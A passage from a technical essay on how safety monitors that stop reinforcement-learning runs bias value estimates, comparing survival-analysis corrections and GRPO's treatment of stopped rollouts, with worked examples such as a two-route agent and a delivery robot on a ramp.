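Runs through m make up 20% of all runs but only 11% of finished ones, so an average over finished runs gives them too little weight. If the monitor stops every run at m, as in the original example, every finished run earned a reward of 10, and the learner estimates route B's value at 10. This error is harmless when route A is worth 8.5, because B's true value of 9.04 is still higher. If A were worth 9.5, the learner would still choose B and get 0.46 less reward per run on average.

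Wang and colleagues prove the general result for a method that learns from single steps. Define the error of a value estimate on one step as

δ = r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)

When V and Q are the true values, δ averages zero for every state and action, which is the Bellman equation again. The method searches for values that make the average recorded error zero. If the stops are ignorable, then in a given state and after a given action η and δ are independent, so the average of their product splits in two:

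E[ηδ | s, a] = P(η = 1 | s, a) × E[δ | s, a] = P(η = 1 | s, a) × 0 = 0

The true values therefore still solve the equation when steps are missing. With informative stops, η and δ are related, so the expectation of their product doesn't factor, and the true values generally no longer solve the equation.

The argument relies on the Markov assumption. If runs that reach state m at high speed fare worse than others and the log omits speed, the runs that continue may not represent the ones that stopped. The argument also assumes that the learner's value function is flexible enough to approximate the true values. A less flexible function can't fit every state closely, and it will fit states that lost many steps less well than the rest.

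### The step into the stopped state

When the monitor stops every run at m, the outcome for a single-step learner depends on whether the log includes the step from the start into m.

Suppose the log discards it. The 800 remaining steps on route B all lead to a reward of 10, so the learner estimates that B always yields 10. Its estimated transition probabilities are wrong, and learning from single steps doesn't correct them. The monitor's decision to stop depended only on the state s′, which is missing from the record, so the stops are informative by the definition above. They fit the main case Wang and colleagues analyse, in which a trajectory breaks off after the action and before the next reward and state.

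A program can easily discard this step by accident. Each Sarsa record, for example, ends with the agent's next action. At m the monitor has ruled out every action, so that field is blank, and a routine that deletes incomplete records will delete all 200 of these records.

If the log keeps the step, it contains 200 arrivals at m in 1,000 runs, and the learner estimates the transition probabilities correctly. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues find that dropout after the state is recorded but before the action is ignorable if it depends only on that state, as a stop at m does. But their result doesn't help at m, because no run continues from there. P(η = 1) is zero at m, so the equation above reduces to 0 = 0, and any value of m satisfies it.

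Keeping the step is still much better than deleting it, which makes the log look complete. If the step is kept, a developer who reads the log will find a state with 200 arrivals and no departures, and will know that its value is a guess.

### A hazard the learner can't see

Informative stops can also mislead a learner whose log keeps every step. Suppose a delivery robot comes to a ramp, and in half of its runs one wheel is loose. The agent records only position and speed, which are the same in both cases. The monitor also has a vibration sensor, and it stops every run with a loose wheel. Runs with no loose wheel earn 10. The stopped runs would have earned 2, because the robot would have climbed the ramp slowly and arrived late.

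Without the monitor, the ramp is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

In 1,000 runs, the learner sees 500 that continue up the ramp, and all of them earn 10. It therefore values the ramp at 10, and another million runs would only make that estimate more precise. If a nearby level path were worth 8, the learner would still choose the ramp and, once the monitor was gone, earn 6. The estimate is also wrong with the monitor in place, when the ramp's value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

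Logging the vibration would split the ramp into two states. The one with sound wheels is worth 10, and the one with a loose wheel has no data, like m. If the monitor missed one loose wheel in ten, fifty runs with a loose wheel would go up the ramp and earn 2, which would give the learner data on that state. Without the vibration reading, the average over the 550 runs that continued would still be about 9.27. With it, the learner would estimate the two values as 10 and 2 and, because each state comes up half the time, average them to get 6.

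The size of the error follows a simple rule. Take all the runs that reach one recorded situation, let Y be the return that each would have earned from there, and let K be 1 for runs that continue and 0 for runs that stop. Then

(average Y of runs that continue) − (average Y of all runs) = Cov(Y, K) / P(K = 1)

The covariance Cov(Y, K) is positive if better runs tend to continue, negative if worse runs tend to continue, and zero if a run's quality is unrelated to whether it continues. At the ramp, the covariance is 2 and half of the runs continue, so the error is 2/0.5 = 4, the difference between 10 and 6.

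A monitor that removes runs with poor returns pushes the learner's value estimate up. Safety monitors usually have this effect if the reward counts the harm. If it doesn't, they can push the estimate down. For example, a racing car might earn reward for speed and lose nothing for a crash, while its monitor reacts to an unlogged reading that goes with very fast driving. The stopped runs may then be the ones with the highest returns, which would lead the learner to undervalue the track.

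### Measured bias

Wang and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation. The state consists of two numbers, there are two actions, and the records come from choosing actions at random. The task is to estimate the value of a fixed rule that picks one action when the two numbers add up to more than zero and the other action when they don't. They compared two formulas for the probability that a trajectory breaks off at a given step:

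informative: 1 / (1 + exp(2.2 + 0.15·S − 0.3·R_next))

ignorable: 1 / (1 + exp(2.2 + 0.15·S − 0.3·R_last))

S is the first of the two state numbers. The formulas differ only in which reward they use. R_last is the previous reward, which is already recorded, and R_next is the reward that will be missing if the trajectory breaks off. When S is 0, the probability is about 10% for a reward of 0, 17% for a reward of 2 and 6% for a reward of −2.

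They generated 250 datasets for each condition and applied a standard single-step method to the remaining steps. The table gives the average error for trajectories of up to ten steps. Coverage is the share of the 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value, so it should be close to 0.95.

| Dropout | Error, 500 trajectories | Coverage | Error, 1,000 trajectories | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
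| None | 0.013 | 0.968 | −0.040 | 0.968 |
| Ignorable | −0.028 | 0.972 | −0.029 | 0.944 |
| Informative | −0.598 | 0.904 | −0.614 | 0.820 |

Ignorable dropout barely changed the average error, as the proof implies. Informative dropout produced an error of about −0.6. Doubling the data didn't reduce this error and made coverage worse, because the estimates varied less from one dataset to the next (their standard deviation fell from 0.82 to 0.59) but stayed centred on the wrong number. In a second setting, where dropout depended half as strongly on the missing reward, the error was also about half as large, at −0.25 and −0.31. The paper's own weighting estimator, covered in the next section, brought the error close to zero.

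The error is negative here because trajectories with a high next reward were more likely to break off. The remaining steps had disproportionately low rewards, so Cov(Y, K) was negative. A safety monitor that removes poor runs makes the error positive instead. The simulation is good evidence that informative stops bias single-step learning and that more data won't help, but its −0.6 doesn't indicate the direction or size of the error under a particular monitor.

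The same paper also studies intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records cover 48 hours of treatment in four-hour blocks, but about 72% of patients have incomplete records because they left intensive care early or died. Wang and colleagues set aside the few deaths and studied the early discharges. Doctors discharge patients who are doing well, so the missing steps are probably good ones, and leaving them out should make the value estimates too low. Correcting for this raised the estimated values of four treatment policies by only 0.02 to 0.11, which is well within the statistical uncertainty, and the true values are unknown.

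To compare estimates against a known answer, the researchers took 4,490 complete patient records and deleted the ends of some. They were more likely to cut a record short if the patient was about to be fully or almost fully conscious in the next block. The estimated value of the doctors' policy fell from 1.08 to 0.50, and the estimates for three policies learned by algorithms fell by 0.68 to 0.72. The confidence intervals were wide, and this was a single synthetic dataset.

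The four policies kept the same order after the deletions because all four estimates fell by similar amounts. A learner that only has to pick the best option can still do so if every estimate is off by the same amount. A safety monitor is unlikely to affect every estimate equally. It never stops a run on route A, so only the estimate for route B is wrong.

### Dropped and masked rollouts

Developers of language models face the same choice, and many of them use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method without a learned value estimate. For each prompt, the model makes a group of attempts, called *rollouts*, and a program scores them. The *advantage* of a rollout is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes choices with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The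 group average serves as the estimate of the prompt's value. Because it is an average over whole episodes, even ignorable stops can distort it if the program leaves out the stopped rollouts.

Most stops in this work happen because a rollout reaches a fixed limit on tokens (words or pieces of words) or turns. These are not safety stops, since nothing harmful would have followed, and developers can raise the limit to see how a rollout would have ended. But an unfinished rollout still needs a score, and the calculation is the same whatever the reason for the stop.

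A group of eight rollouts might include four that succeed with a reward of 1, two that fail with a reward of 0, and two that are cut off. The program can score the two that were cut off as zero. It can *mask* them, which means that they count as zero in the group average but don't contribute to the update. Or it can drop them and compute the average from the other six.

| Treatment of the two stops | Group average | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Advantage of a stop |
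|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored zero | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Masked | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | no update |
| Dropped | 0.67 | +0.71 | −1.41 | no update |

Papers often use "masked" for both of the last two rows. The advantages of the successes come from a formula in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026). If every rollout either succeeds or fails, each success has an advantage equal to the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. That is √(4/4) = 1 when the stops count as failures and √(2/4) ≈ 0.71 when the program drops them.

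Scoring the two stopped rollouts as zero gives the right average if neither would have succeeded, while dropping them gives the right average if they would have succeeded as often as the finished ones, two times in three. *SWE-Master* (2026), a project that trains agents to fix faults in software, measured the actual rate in its own setting. Early in training, about 20% of the agent's rollouts ran out of tokens or turns. When the researchers tested the code from those rollouts, about 24.3% had already fixed the fault, but the agent had kept checking its work instead of submitting it. At that rate, the true average for the group of eight would be (4 + 2 × 0.243)/8 ≈ 0.56, which is closer to the 0.5 from scoring the stops as zero than to the 0.67 from dropping them.

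*DAPO* (2025), a training system for mathematical reasoning from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes the case for masking, which means leaving overlong rollouts out of the update. By default, the system penalised every rollout that exceeded the length limit. The paper argues that this adds noise, because the model may be penalised for sound reasoning that was only too long. Masking these rollouts made training more stable and raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also masks overlong rollouts, partly to avoid discouraging long exploration.

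Other experiments went the opposite way. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares all three treatments on a model with seven billion parameters and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. When the program dropped the overlong rollouts, accuracy among the finished ones rose as intended. But a growing share of rollouts hit the limit, and overall accuracy fell. The report explains this by splitting the expected reward for a prompt into two factors:

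expected reward = (share of rollouts that finish) × (accuracy of those that finish)

Dropping the stops trains only the second factor, accuracy on finished rollouts. A model that goes from finishing 60% of its rollouts with 50% accuracy to finishing 40% with 60% accuracy has improved by that measure, although its overall accuracy has dropped from 30% to 24%. Training allows this because, as the table for the group of eight shows, a failure has an advantage of −1.41 and a stop has none, so the update discourages wrong answers but not reaching the token limit. Masking the stops but keeping them in the average gave results between those of the other two methods. When the researchers later tested the models with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, which few answers reach, all three were equally accurate. They chose to score overlong rollouts as zero, which also taught the model to give shorter answers.

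Similarly, in *VL Norm* (2025), the method that masks overlong rollouts produced the longest responses of any method compared. The paper suggests that this is because those rollouts incur no penalty. In *SWE-Master*, masking made the reward decline until training collapsed.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. In Skywork's own main training run, about 40% of responses hit the limit at first, while *DAPO* allowed more than 20,000 tokens and so may have had far fewer stopped responses to mask. The result also depends on when in training the comparison is made. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), on models that write code, found that masking more of the overlong responses made performance peak sooner and at a lower level. Masking only the overlong responses that were wrong or repetitive was the most stable option. *SWE-Master* offers a third explanation, that the earlier project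 which recommended masking used easier tasks and a model without the same preparatory training.

*MRC-MMAgent* (2026) studies an agent that plays several roles, and its mask hides parts of a rollout from the update rather than whole rollouts, but the algebra has the same form as the covariance rule above. The paper derives that masking leaves the average update unchanged only if the hidden part's contribution to that update is uncorrelated with the advantage. *SWE-Master* masks one type of stop that plausibly meets this condition, in which the agent's isolated software environment fails to start because of a hardware or storage fault. The fault is unrelated to the agent's choices, so leaving out those rollouts only reduces the amount of data.

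Dropping a whole group also avoids distorting an average. *Selective Rollout* (2026) stops a group partway if its rollouts have been too similar so far, because when all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from them. The rule uses only recorded steps. In tests on simulated household tasks, it saved about 14% of the steps and preserved 96.7% of the total size of the advantages.

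Of these cases, *OpenSearch-VL* (2026) is the closest to a safety monitor. It trains agents to answer questions about images by searching the web, and treats a rollout as lost after three tool errors in a row, so the stop depends on signs of trouble and not just on length. Discarding these rollouts entirely barely improved on ordinary GRPO, raising average accuracy on three benchmarks from 67.6 to 67.7. The paper's own method keeps them in the group average but updates the model only on their steps before the errors began. It also sets any negative advantage for a stopped rollout to zero, so that the model doesn't unlearn a good start. This method raised average accuracy to 71.8.

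The paper acknowledges that the last rule biases the update, because it removes negative advantages from stopped rollouts but keeps positive ones. In a sample of about 48,000 stopped rollouts, 91.8% had a negative advantage that the rule set to zero. This trade-off may be worthwhile for failed web searches, since the steps before an error are often sound. But the steps before a safety stop may have led the agent into danger, and the rule would never discourage them.

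*SWE-Master* got its best results by testing the code from stopped rollouts. When a rollout reaches its limit, the program submits the unfinished code, runs the tests, and gives half the usual reward if they pass. Training remained stable with this method. It is safe to run tests on unfinished code, but to find out what a robot would have done after a safety stop, developers have to let it continue unless they have a simulator good enough to play out the rest of the run.

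## What survival analysis can correct

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics for analyzing the time until an event such as death or relapse, has several methods for handling patients who leave a study early. Developers can apply some of them to stopped episodes. These methods estimate what the incomplete records would have contained on average, so they make sense only if there would have been more to record had the episode not been stopped.

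### Dropout, death and safety stops

When a patient moves away or dies, a study stops receiving data about them. A patient who moved still has a blood pressure, even though the study won't measure it, but a dead patient has none. Park, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death*, apply this distinction to rules that choose treatments at several points in time. They argue that outcomes after death are undefined, not just missing, and that analysts misuse censoring corrections when they treat deaths as dropouts. Used this way, a correction estimates how ill the dead patients would be if they were alive.

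*Q-Learning with Censored Data* (Goldberg and Kosorok, 2012) handles both death and dropout in one algorithm. The reward is survival time, so the algorithm sets the value after a death to zero. A patient who drops out goes on living for an unknown time, and the algorithm corrects for that missing time.

Whether a safety stop resembles a death or a dropout depends on whether the developers want the value with the monitor or without it. If the monitor will stay, the stop at m works like a death. The agent earns nothing afterwards, so the records are complete and need no correction. A correction would wrongly raise the estimate for route B from 8 to 9.04 by including reward that the agent will never collect. Censoring corrections matter only if the monitor will be gone, when the stop works like a dropout because the run would have continued without the monitor.

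A similar problem arises in medicine when doctors start treatment because a patient's blood values look bad, but an analyst wants to know the patient's risk without treatment. *Prediction meets causal inference* treats the start of treatment as censoring, as a developer might treat the monitor's intervention. Clinical trial statisticians call such a target a *hypothetical estimand*, meaning the result the trial would have had if some event, such as a change of medication, had not occurred. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* applies the same kind of correction to estimate such results.

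Park and colleagues handle deaths by estimating the average outcome among *always-survivors*, the patients who would live through every possible treatment sequence. With two decisions and two options each, there are four sequences. An always-survivor has an outcome whichever sequence the doctors choose, so the average is well defined. Nobody can observe who belongs to the group, because each patient receives only one sequence. To estimate membership, the method assumes that treatment never kills a patient who would have lived without it. Anyone who would survive untreated is then an always-survivor, so the analyst can use the probability of surviving untreated as the probability of membership. The method also assumes that, given the recorded history, always-survivors have the same average outcomes as the survivors in the data.

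The always-survivors are the 80% of runs that would finish on either route. Among them, B yields 10 and A yields 8.5. That comparison is correct, but the agent can't tell at the start which runs are always-survivors. Park and colleagues suggest applying the learned rule only to patients whose estimated probability of being always-survivors is above a threshold such as 0.95. Every run on route B starts with the same probability of 0.8, so none would qualify.

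The distinction made little difference in their simulation. With data from 2,000 patients, their method made the right decision for always-survivors 99.2% of the time, compared with 98.7% for a method that treated deaths as dropouts. The larger risk for developers is answering the wrong question by correcting for stops that will keep happening.

### Weighting by the chance of being observed

In the clinic example, half of the 40 severe patients stopped coming. Each severe patient who stayed can stand in for one who left, so the clinic counts each of them twice. That gives 54 + 2 × 10 = 74 survivors among 60 + 2 × 20 = 100 patients, which is the true rate. This method, called *inverse-probability weighting*, gives each fully observed case a weight of one divided by its probability of being fully observed.

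The same method works for runs that reach a recorded situation s. Let Y be the return that a run would earn from there, let K be 1 if the monitor lets the run continue and 0 if it stops it, and let G(s) be the probability that K = 1. The analyst enters K × Y / G(s) for each run, so a stopped run contributes 0. On average,

E[K × Y / G(s) | s] = E[K | s] × E[Y | s] / G(s) = G(s) × E[Y | s] / G(s) = E[Y | s]

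The first equality requires K and Y to be independent given s, meaning that the stop is ignorable. The last equality requires G(s) to be above zero. This condition, called *positivity*, means that every kind of case has some chance of being observed to the end.

A run usually passes many checks. If the probabilities of passing three of them are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the run has a 0.36 chance of passing all three, so its weight is 1/0.36, or about 2.8. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* weights patients in the same way, by modeling the probability of censoring at each visit and multiplying the inverse probabilities of remaining uncensored.

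The probabilities have to reflect each case's condition. In an illustration from *Informative Censoring*, a hospital discharges 80 of 100 COVID-19 patients alive before day 30. Giving each of the remaining 20 a weight of 5 would treat the two groups as equally ill, although the discharged patients are healthier. The condition also has to be up to date. In *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments*, Garriga, Mesinovic and colleagues (2026) point out that dropout can be informative given what was known at the start and still be ignorable given the history up to the moment of dropout. For a monitor, the weight at each check should therefore use the state the monitor judged, not the state at the start of the episode.

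Long episodes produce large weights. A run that passes 50 checks, each with probability 0.9, has a weight of about 194, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. The review *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* lists extreme weights as a drawback of the method and a correct model of dropout as one of its requirements. Developers of a software monitor have an advantage over a clinic here, because they can set and log the probability that a run continues.

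### Letting some runs through

Suppose the developers of the two-route agent let one in four of the runs that reach m continue, chosen at random. Of 1,000 runs on route B, 800 finish with a reward of 10, 150 stop at m, and 50 continue. Of those 50, about 45 earn 8 and 5 end in harm. The runs that continue get a weight of 4, so the estimate is

(800 × 10 + 4 × (45 × 8 − 5 × 20)) / 1,000 = (8,000 + 1,040) / 1,000 = 9.04

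This is route B's value without the monitor. Choosing at random makes the stops ignorable, as long as nobody overrides the choice. If a technician vetoes the runs that look worst, the stops become informative again.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier. With no monitor, each run on route B contributes 10, 8 or −20 to the average, with a variance of 17.8. With the monitor and weighting, 80% of runs contribute 10, 15% contribute 0, 4.5% contribute 32 and 0.5% contribute −80, which raises the variance to 76.4.

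Harm now occurs in 0.5% of runs instead of 2%, but the developers need more runs. Suppose they want a standard error of 0.27, half of B's 0.54 lead over A.

| Runs let through at m | Weight | Variance per run | Share of runs that end in harm | Runs needed | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 17.8 | 2% | 244 | 4.9 |
| 1 in 4 | 4 | 76.4 | 0.5% | 1,048 | 5.2 |
| 1 in 20 | 20 | 388.7 | 0.1% | 5,332 | 5.3 |

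Letting fewer runs through hardly changes the expected number of harms for a given amount of information about m, because that information comes from the runs that continue, and one in ten of those ends in harm. The same harm is spread over a longer period, which may still be worthwhile if the developers can stop the trial as soon as something goes wrong.

Small trials can also give misleading estimates. In 100 runs on route B, about 20 reach m and 5 of those continue. There is a 59% chance that none of the five ends in harm, in which case the estimate for B would be 9.6.

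Weights matter for averages over whole runs and for single steps whose chance of being recorded depends on their own reward. A single-step learner that keeps the step into m doesn't need them, because it can learn from the 50 runs that continue, as the previous section showed. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, weighting barely changed the average error under ignorable dropout.

### Censored Q-learning

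Survival time is a reward of that second sort. Suppose a stage of treatment lasts either 2 or 10 months, with equal probability, so the average is 6. Patients leave the study at a random time between 0 and 20 months, for reasons unrelated to their health. Researchers observe the end of 90% of the short stages but only 50% of the long ones, so the completed stages average about 4.9 months. *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* explains that, in general, cases with long times are more likely to be censored, so excluding censored cases leaves too many short ones. Weighting each completed short stage by 1/0.9 and each completed long stage by 1/0.5 brings the average back to 6.

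Goldberg and Kosorok build these weights into Q-learning. Their algorithm starts with the last stage of treatment and works backward. At each stage t it chooses the function Q that minimises the average of

[ δ / S(elapsed time) ] × ( R + max Q_next − Q )²

Here R is the length of the stage, δ is 1 if the patient was still in the study at the end of it, and S(elapsed time) is the estimated probability that a patient stays in the study at least that long. The left bracket is the weight, and the right bracket is the usual Q-learning error. The algorithm begins with the last stage, which is a problem because patients have different numbers of stages. Goldberg and Kosorok therefore pad short records with empty stages of length zero, and they prove that this leaves the value of every policy unchanged.

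They tested the algorithm on a simulated three-year cancer trial. At each stage, the patient received either an aggressive treatment, which shrank the tumour more but did more harm to the patient's general health, or a milder one. With up to 30% of the records censored, patients treated under the learned rules survived slightly over 17 months on average, compared with 17.85 months under the best possible rule. Every fixed sequence of treatments did worse than the learned rules. Ignoring the censoring made a fairly small difference when censoring times were spread evenly, but deleting the censored records led to substantially worse rules when half of the records were censored and few patients stayed in the trial for long.

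The method assumes that dropout is independent of both the patient's condition and the survival time, and that patients have some chance of staying until the end of the study period. Goldberg and Kosorok left out higher rates of dropout spread evenly over time because those would have required every patient to leave before the three years were up. A robot whose radio link fails at random could meet the independence assumption, but a safety monitor violates it because it stops runs based on their condition.

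Later methods allow dropout to depend on recorded information. Paul and Greiner (2025), in *Censoring-Aware Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning for Estimating Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Censored Outcomes*, tested one on partly simulated hospital data with about 62% of records censored. In some tests, censoring depended on two recorded blood values. When these tests had three treatment options and used a misspecified model of how patients had received their treatments, the method chose the right first treatment in 80% of cases, compared with 67% for a competing method. The competing method also adjusts for censoring, but differently, so the difference doesn't measure how much the correction contributes. The tests suggest that learning can work when most records are incomplete, as long as the data include the reasons they are incomplete.

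### Adding a model of the missing part

Weighting ignores everything the learner believes about m. A *doubly robust* estimate starts from that belief and uses the observed runs to correct it. If V̂ is the learner's estimate of the continuation value, each run that reaches m contributes

V̂ + (K / G) × (Y − V̂)

A stopped run contributes V̂ alone. A run that continues adds the weighted difference between what it earned and what the learner expected.

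Suppose a neural network has overestimated the value of m at 10. If one run in four continues and each of those runs gets a weight of 4, the contributions average 10 + (5.2 − 10) = 5.2, so the correct weight corrects the model's error in the estimate. If instead the model is right but the developers think half of the runs continue, they use a weight of 2. The correction then averages 0.5 × (5.2 − 5.2) = 0, and the estimate is again 5.2. If both the model and the weight are wrong, the estimate is wrong too. With V̂ = 10 and a weight of 2, the estimate for m is 7.6, and B comes out at 9.52. When both are right, the model also reduces the variance per run from 76.4 to 60.1.

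Garriga and colleagues developed an estimate of this kind for sequences of treatments, with one weighted correction per step. They assume that at each step, given the recorded history, whether a patient stays in the study is independent of future survival, and that patients with any history have some chance of staying. They compared the combined estimate with weighting alone and a model alone on simulated patients whose true treatment effects they knew. For predictions of survival two steps ahead, the typical error was 0.081 for weighting, 0.058 for the model and 0.030 for the combination. At eight steps, the errors were 0.237, 0.047 and 0.043. Weighting became much worse because its weights multiply over the steps. Those weights also corrected for how patients had received their treatments, so censoring doesn't explain all of the increase.

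In Park and colleagues' simulation with 2,000 patients, weighting alone had a standard error of 2.25, compared with 0.48 for a model alone and 0.63 for the combined estimate. The combined estimate was slightly noisier than the model but stayed close to the truth in five tests in which some of its components could be wrong. In a sixth test, too many components were wrong, and the estimate was off by 1.39 even with 5,000 patients. So developers who use a doubly robust estimate still have to get at least one of its two parts right.

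### When the monitor saw more than the log

All of these corrections assume that the stops are ignorable given the log, which the records alone can't confirm. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, considered an animal exposed to several possible causes of death. Each cause has an age at which the animal would die if that were the only risk, but an experiment reveals only the lowest of these ages and its cause. Tsiatis proved that for any pattern of deaths, some model in which these ages are independent of each other fits exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that they are independent.

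The error can be large. In his example with two diseases, the true chance of surviving to age 5 if the first disease were the only risk is 61%. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence would calculate 17% or 47%, depending on how strongly the two risks are related, even with unlimited data. For an agent, the competing risks are a safety stop and harm. The log shows which came first, but the same log could come from a monitor that stops runs at random or from one that stops exactly the runs that were about to fail.

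More recent methods can recover some information by making extra assumptions. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) assumes that certain recorded factors have no effect on one of the risks, which is called an exclusion restriction. Under this restriction, an analyst can find the ratio of two factors' effects without knowing how the risks depend on each other. The ratio might show that speed matters twice as much as slope for the danger at m, but it wouldn't show whether m is worth more than 2.5, the value at which B overtakes A.

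Wang and colleagues use a different piece of extra information to correct for informative stops. They want to weight each recorded step by the inverse of its chance of being recorded, but that chance now depends on the next reward, which is missing in exactly the cases where the record breaks off. They cite a proof that the data can't determine such weights without further information, even if the analyst knows the general form of all the formulas. Their method needs a *shadow variable*, a logged quantity that

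- helps to predict the next reward and state among the recorded steps, and
- has no influence of its own on whether the record breaks off, once the present state, the action, and the next reward and state are fixed.

In the ramp example, the delivery robot earns 10 with sound wheels and 2 with a loose wheel that the log doesn't record. Suppose again that the monitor misses one loose wheel in ten, and that the log contains the date of each robot's last service. Of 500 recently serviced robots, 100 have a loose wheel, and of 500 overdue ones, 400 do.

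| | Earned 10 | Earned 2 | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently serviced | 400 | 10 | 90 |
| Overdue | 100 | 40 | 360 |

To correct the plain average of 9.27, the analyst looks for one weight, a, for runs that earned 10 and another, b, for runs that earned 2. The weighted runs have to add up to 500 in each row:

400a + 10b = 500

100a + 40b = 500

The solution is a = 1 and b = 10. The corrected average is (500 × 10 + 10 × 50 × 2) / 1,000 = 6, the true value, even though the log never recorded a loose wheel. Wang and colleagues' method solves a more general version of the same equations. It sets the weights so that the weighted totals over the observed steps match totals known for all steps, including those where the record breaks off.

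With 500 trajectories, weighting cut the error in their simulation from −0.598 to −0.016, and 98% of the confidence intervals then contained the true value. With 1,000 trajectories, the remaining error was −0.023. They also corrected the shortened intensive-care records, using the patient's previous consciousness score as the shadow variable. The estimated value of the doctors' policy rose to 0.99, close to the 1.08 from the complete records, and the estimates for the other three policies were within 0.09 of their complete-record values.

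The conditions of both tests favoured the method, because the researchers wrote the dropout rules and left the shadow variable out of them. With a real monitor, developers would have to argue that the shadow variable does not directly affect dropout. If a supervisor checks the service date and watches overdue robots more closely, the equations for the ramp give the wrong weights, and developers could not detect the error from the log. The method also needs the correct form for the dropout formula and some chance of observing every kind of step.

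### When the monitor never lets a run through

The ramp equations could be solved because the monitor missed some loose wheels. If it catches all of them, no run earns 2, and the equations become 400a = 500 and 100a = 500, which have no common solution.

The same problem arises at m even if the log contains everything the monitor used. The stop is then ignorable, but the probability of continuing is zero, so the weight would be one divided by zero. Software may not report an error, because it computes weights only for runs that continue past m, and none do. It returns 8 for route B if it divides the weighted total by all 1,000 runs, and 10 if it divides by the sum of the weights. A doubly robust estimate returns whatever value the model assigned to m.

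Developers therefore face a dilemma. If the monitor reacts to something outside the log, the censoring is usually informative. If they log everything it reacts to, and it always gives the same verdict in the same state, positivity fails. (Importance sampling, which reweights records from one policy to evaluate another, has the same difficulty if a recovery policy always takes over in the same states.)

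Incomplete logs can make this problem hard to notice. If the monitor on the ramp catches every loose wheel but the log doesn't mention wheels, the log shows only that half of the runs continue. Each continuing run gets a weight of 2, which looks harmless, but the weighted estimate is 2 × 500 × 10 / 1,000 = 10 instead of 6. Logging the vibration would show that data are missing, though it wouldn't supply them.

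Some monitors avoid the dilemma without deliberately taking risks. Wachi and colleagues' monitor, for example, may let later runs continue through a state where it stopped earlier ones. Those later runs supply the missing data, as long as the environment hasn't changed in the meantime. For states that the monitor keeps forbidding, including the truly dangerous ones, developers must still either let some runs through or use information from outside the log.

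### Estimates that avoid real harm

One way to bring in such information is to simulate the rest of each stopped run. The medical counterpart predicts the missing survival time. In *Tree based weighted learning for estimating individualized treatment rules with censored data*, Cui, Zhu and Kosorok (2017) keep the observed time for patients who died during the study. For a patient who dropped out, they substitute the expected survival time of a similar patient who received the same treatment and lived at least until the point of dropout. This avoids unstable weights but still assumes that dropout is independent of survival given the recorded information. The theory also requires positivity, meaning that every type of patient has some chance of staying, because the predictions come from the records of patients who stayed.

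A physics simulator can estimate the continuation value at m because it doesn't rely on the logged episodes to model what follows. The developers run the agent's policy from m many times in the simulator and use the average return as the continuation value. They have to assume that the simulator reproduces the relevant dangers, including any that the monitor sensed but the log didn't record. For example, a simulator that always starts with undamaged wheels would give the ramp a value of 10.

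The simulator doesn't have to be exact to settle a choice. If p is the chance of harm after m, the continuation value is 8 − 28p, and route B is worth

8 + 0.2 × (8 − 28p) = 9.6 − 5.6p

Route B is worth more than route A's 8.5 as long as p is below about 19.6%. If the simulator's estimate of p is 5% when the true chance is 10%, the estimated value of B is 9.32 instead of 9.04, and the choice is still right. But if the estimate is 10% and the true chance is 25%, B is worth only 8.2 and the agent should have taken A.

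Developers with no usable simulator can calculate bounds on B's value from just the best and worst returns that could follow m. If these are 8 and −20, B is worth between 8 − 4 = 4 and 8 + 1.6 = 9.6. Route A's 8.5 is inside this range, so the bounds don't show which route is better, and more runs that stop at m wouldn't narrow them. Worst-case bounds in survival analysis have the same weakness, and *A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model* (2022) describes them as wide.

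The width of the range is the share of stopped runs multiplied by the difference between the best and worst returns, here 0.2 × 28 = 5.6, so the bounds are more useful when stops are rare. If only 2% of the runs on route B reached m, B's average return would be at least 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4, which would beat A however dangerous m was. With these rewards, B must have the higher average return whenever fewer than 5% of its runs stop. This holds only if −20 is the worst possible return. If harm could give a return of −200, B's average return could be as low as 5.8 with only 2% of runs stopped.

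*Sensitivity analysis* falls between reporting a single estimate and reporting the full range. The analyst varies the unknown assumption to find where the conclusion changes. In survival analysis, this assumption is often the strength of the dependence between dropout and outcome. Fixing that strength lets the analyst calculate a survival curve, but according to *A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model*, the curve can be badly biased if the assumed strength is wrong. Trying several strengths shows how much the curve depends on the assumption.

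For route B, the developers would vary p, the chance of harm after m. The better route changes when p crosses 19.6%, so they only have to judge whether p is clearly above or below that figure. Crash tests of a similar machine or an experienced operator's opinion might be enough, even if neither could reliably put p at 10%. If plausible values of p lie on both sides of 19.6%, the developers can't tell from the existing records which route is better without the monitor.

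## What the agent never experiences

If the developers learned from a simulator that m is worth exactly 5.2 and wrote that number into the learner's targets, the learner would value route B correctly at 9.04. It still wouldn't have learned how to act at m, because no recorded run includes an action there. The agent's behaviour at m would be a by-product of what it learned elsewhere.

This lack of practice can also keep the agent from learning to avoid harm at m. The value of 5.2 is based on harm following in one run in ten. If practice at m could reduce that to one run in fifty, m would be worth 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × (−20) = 7.44, and route B would be worth 9.49. Correcting the recorded values can't produce this improvement, because the corrections only estimate how well the present policy would do.

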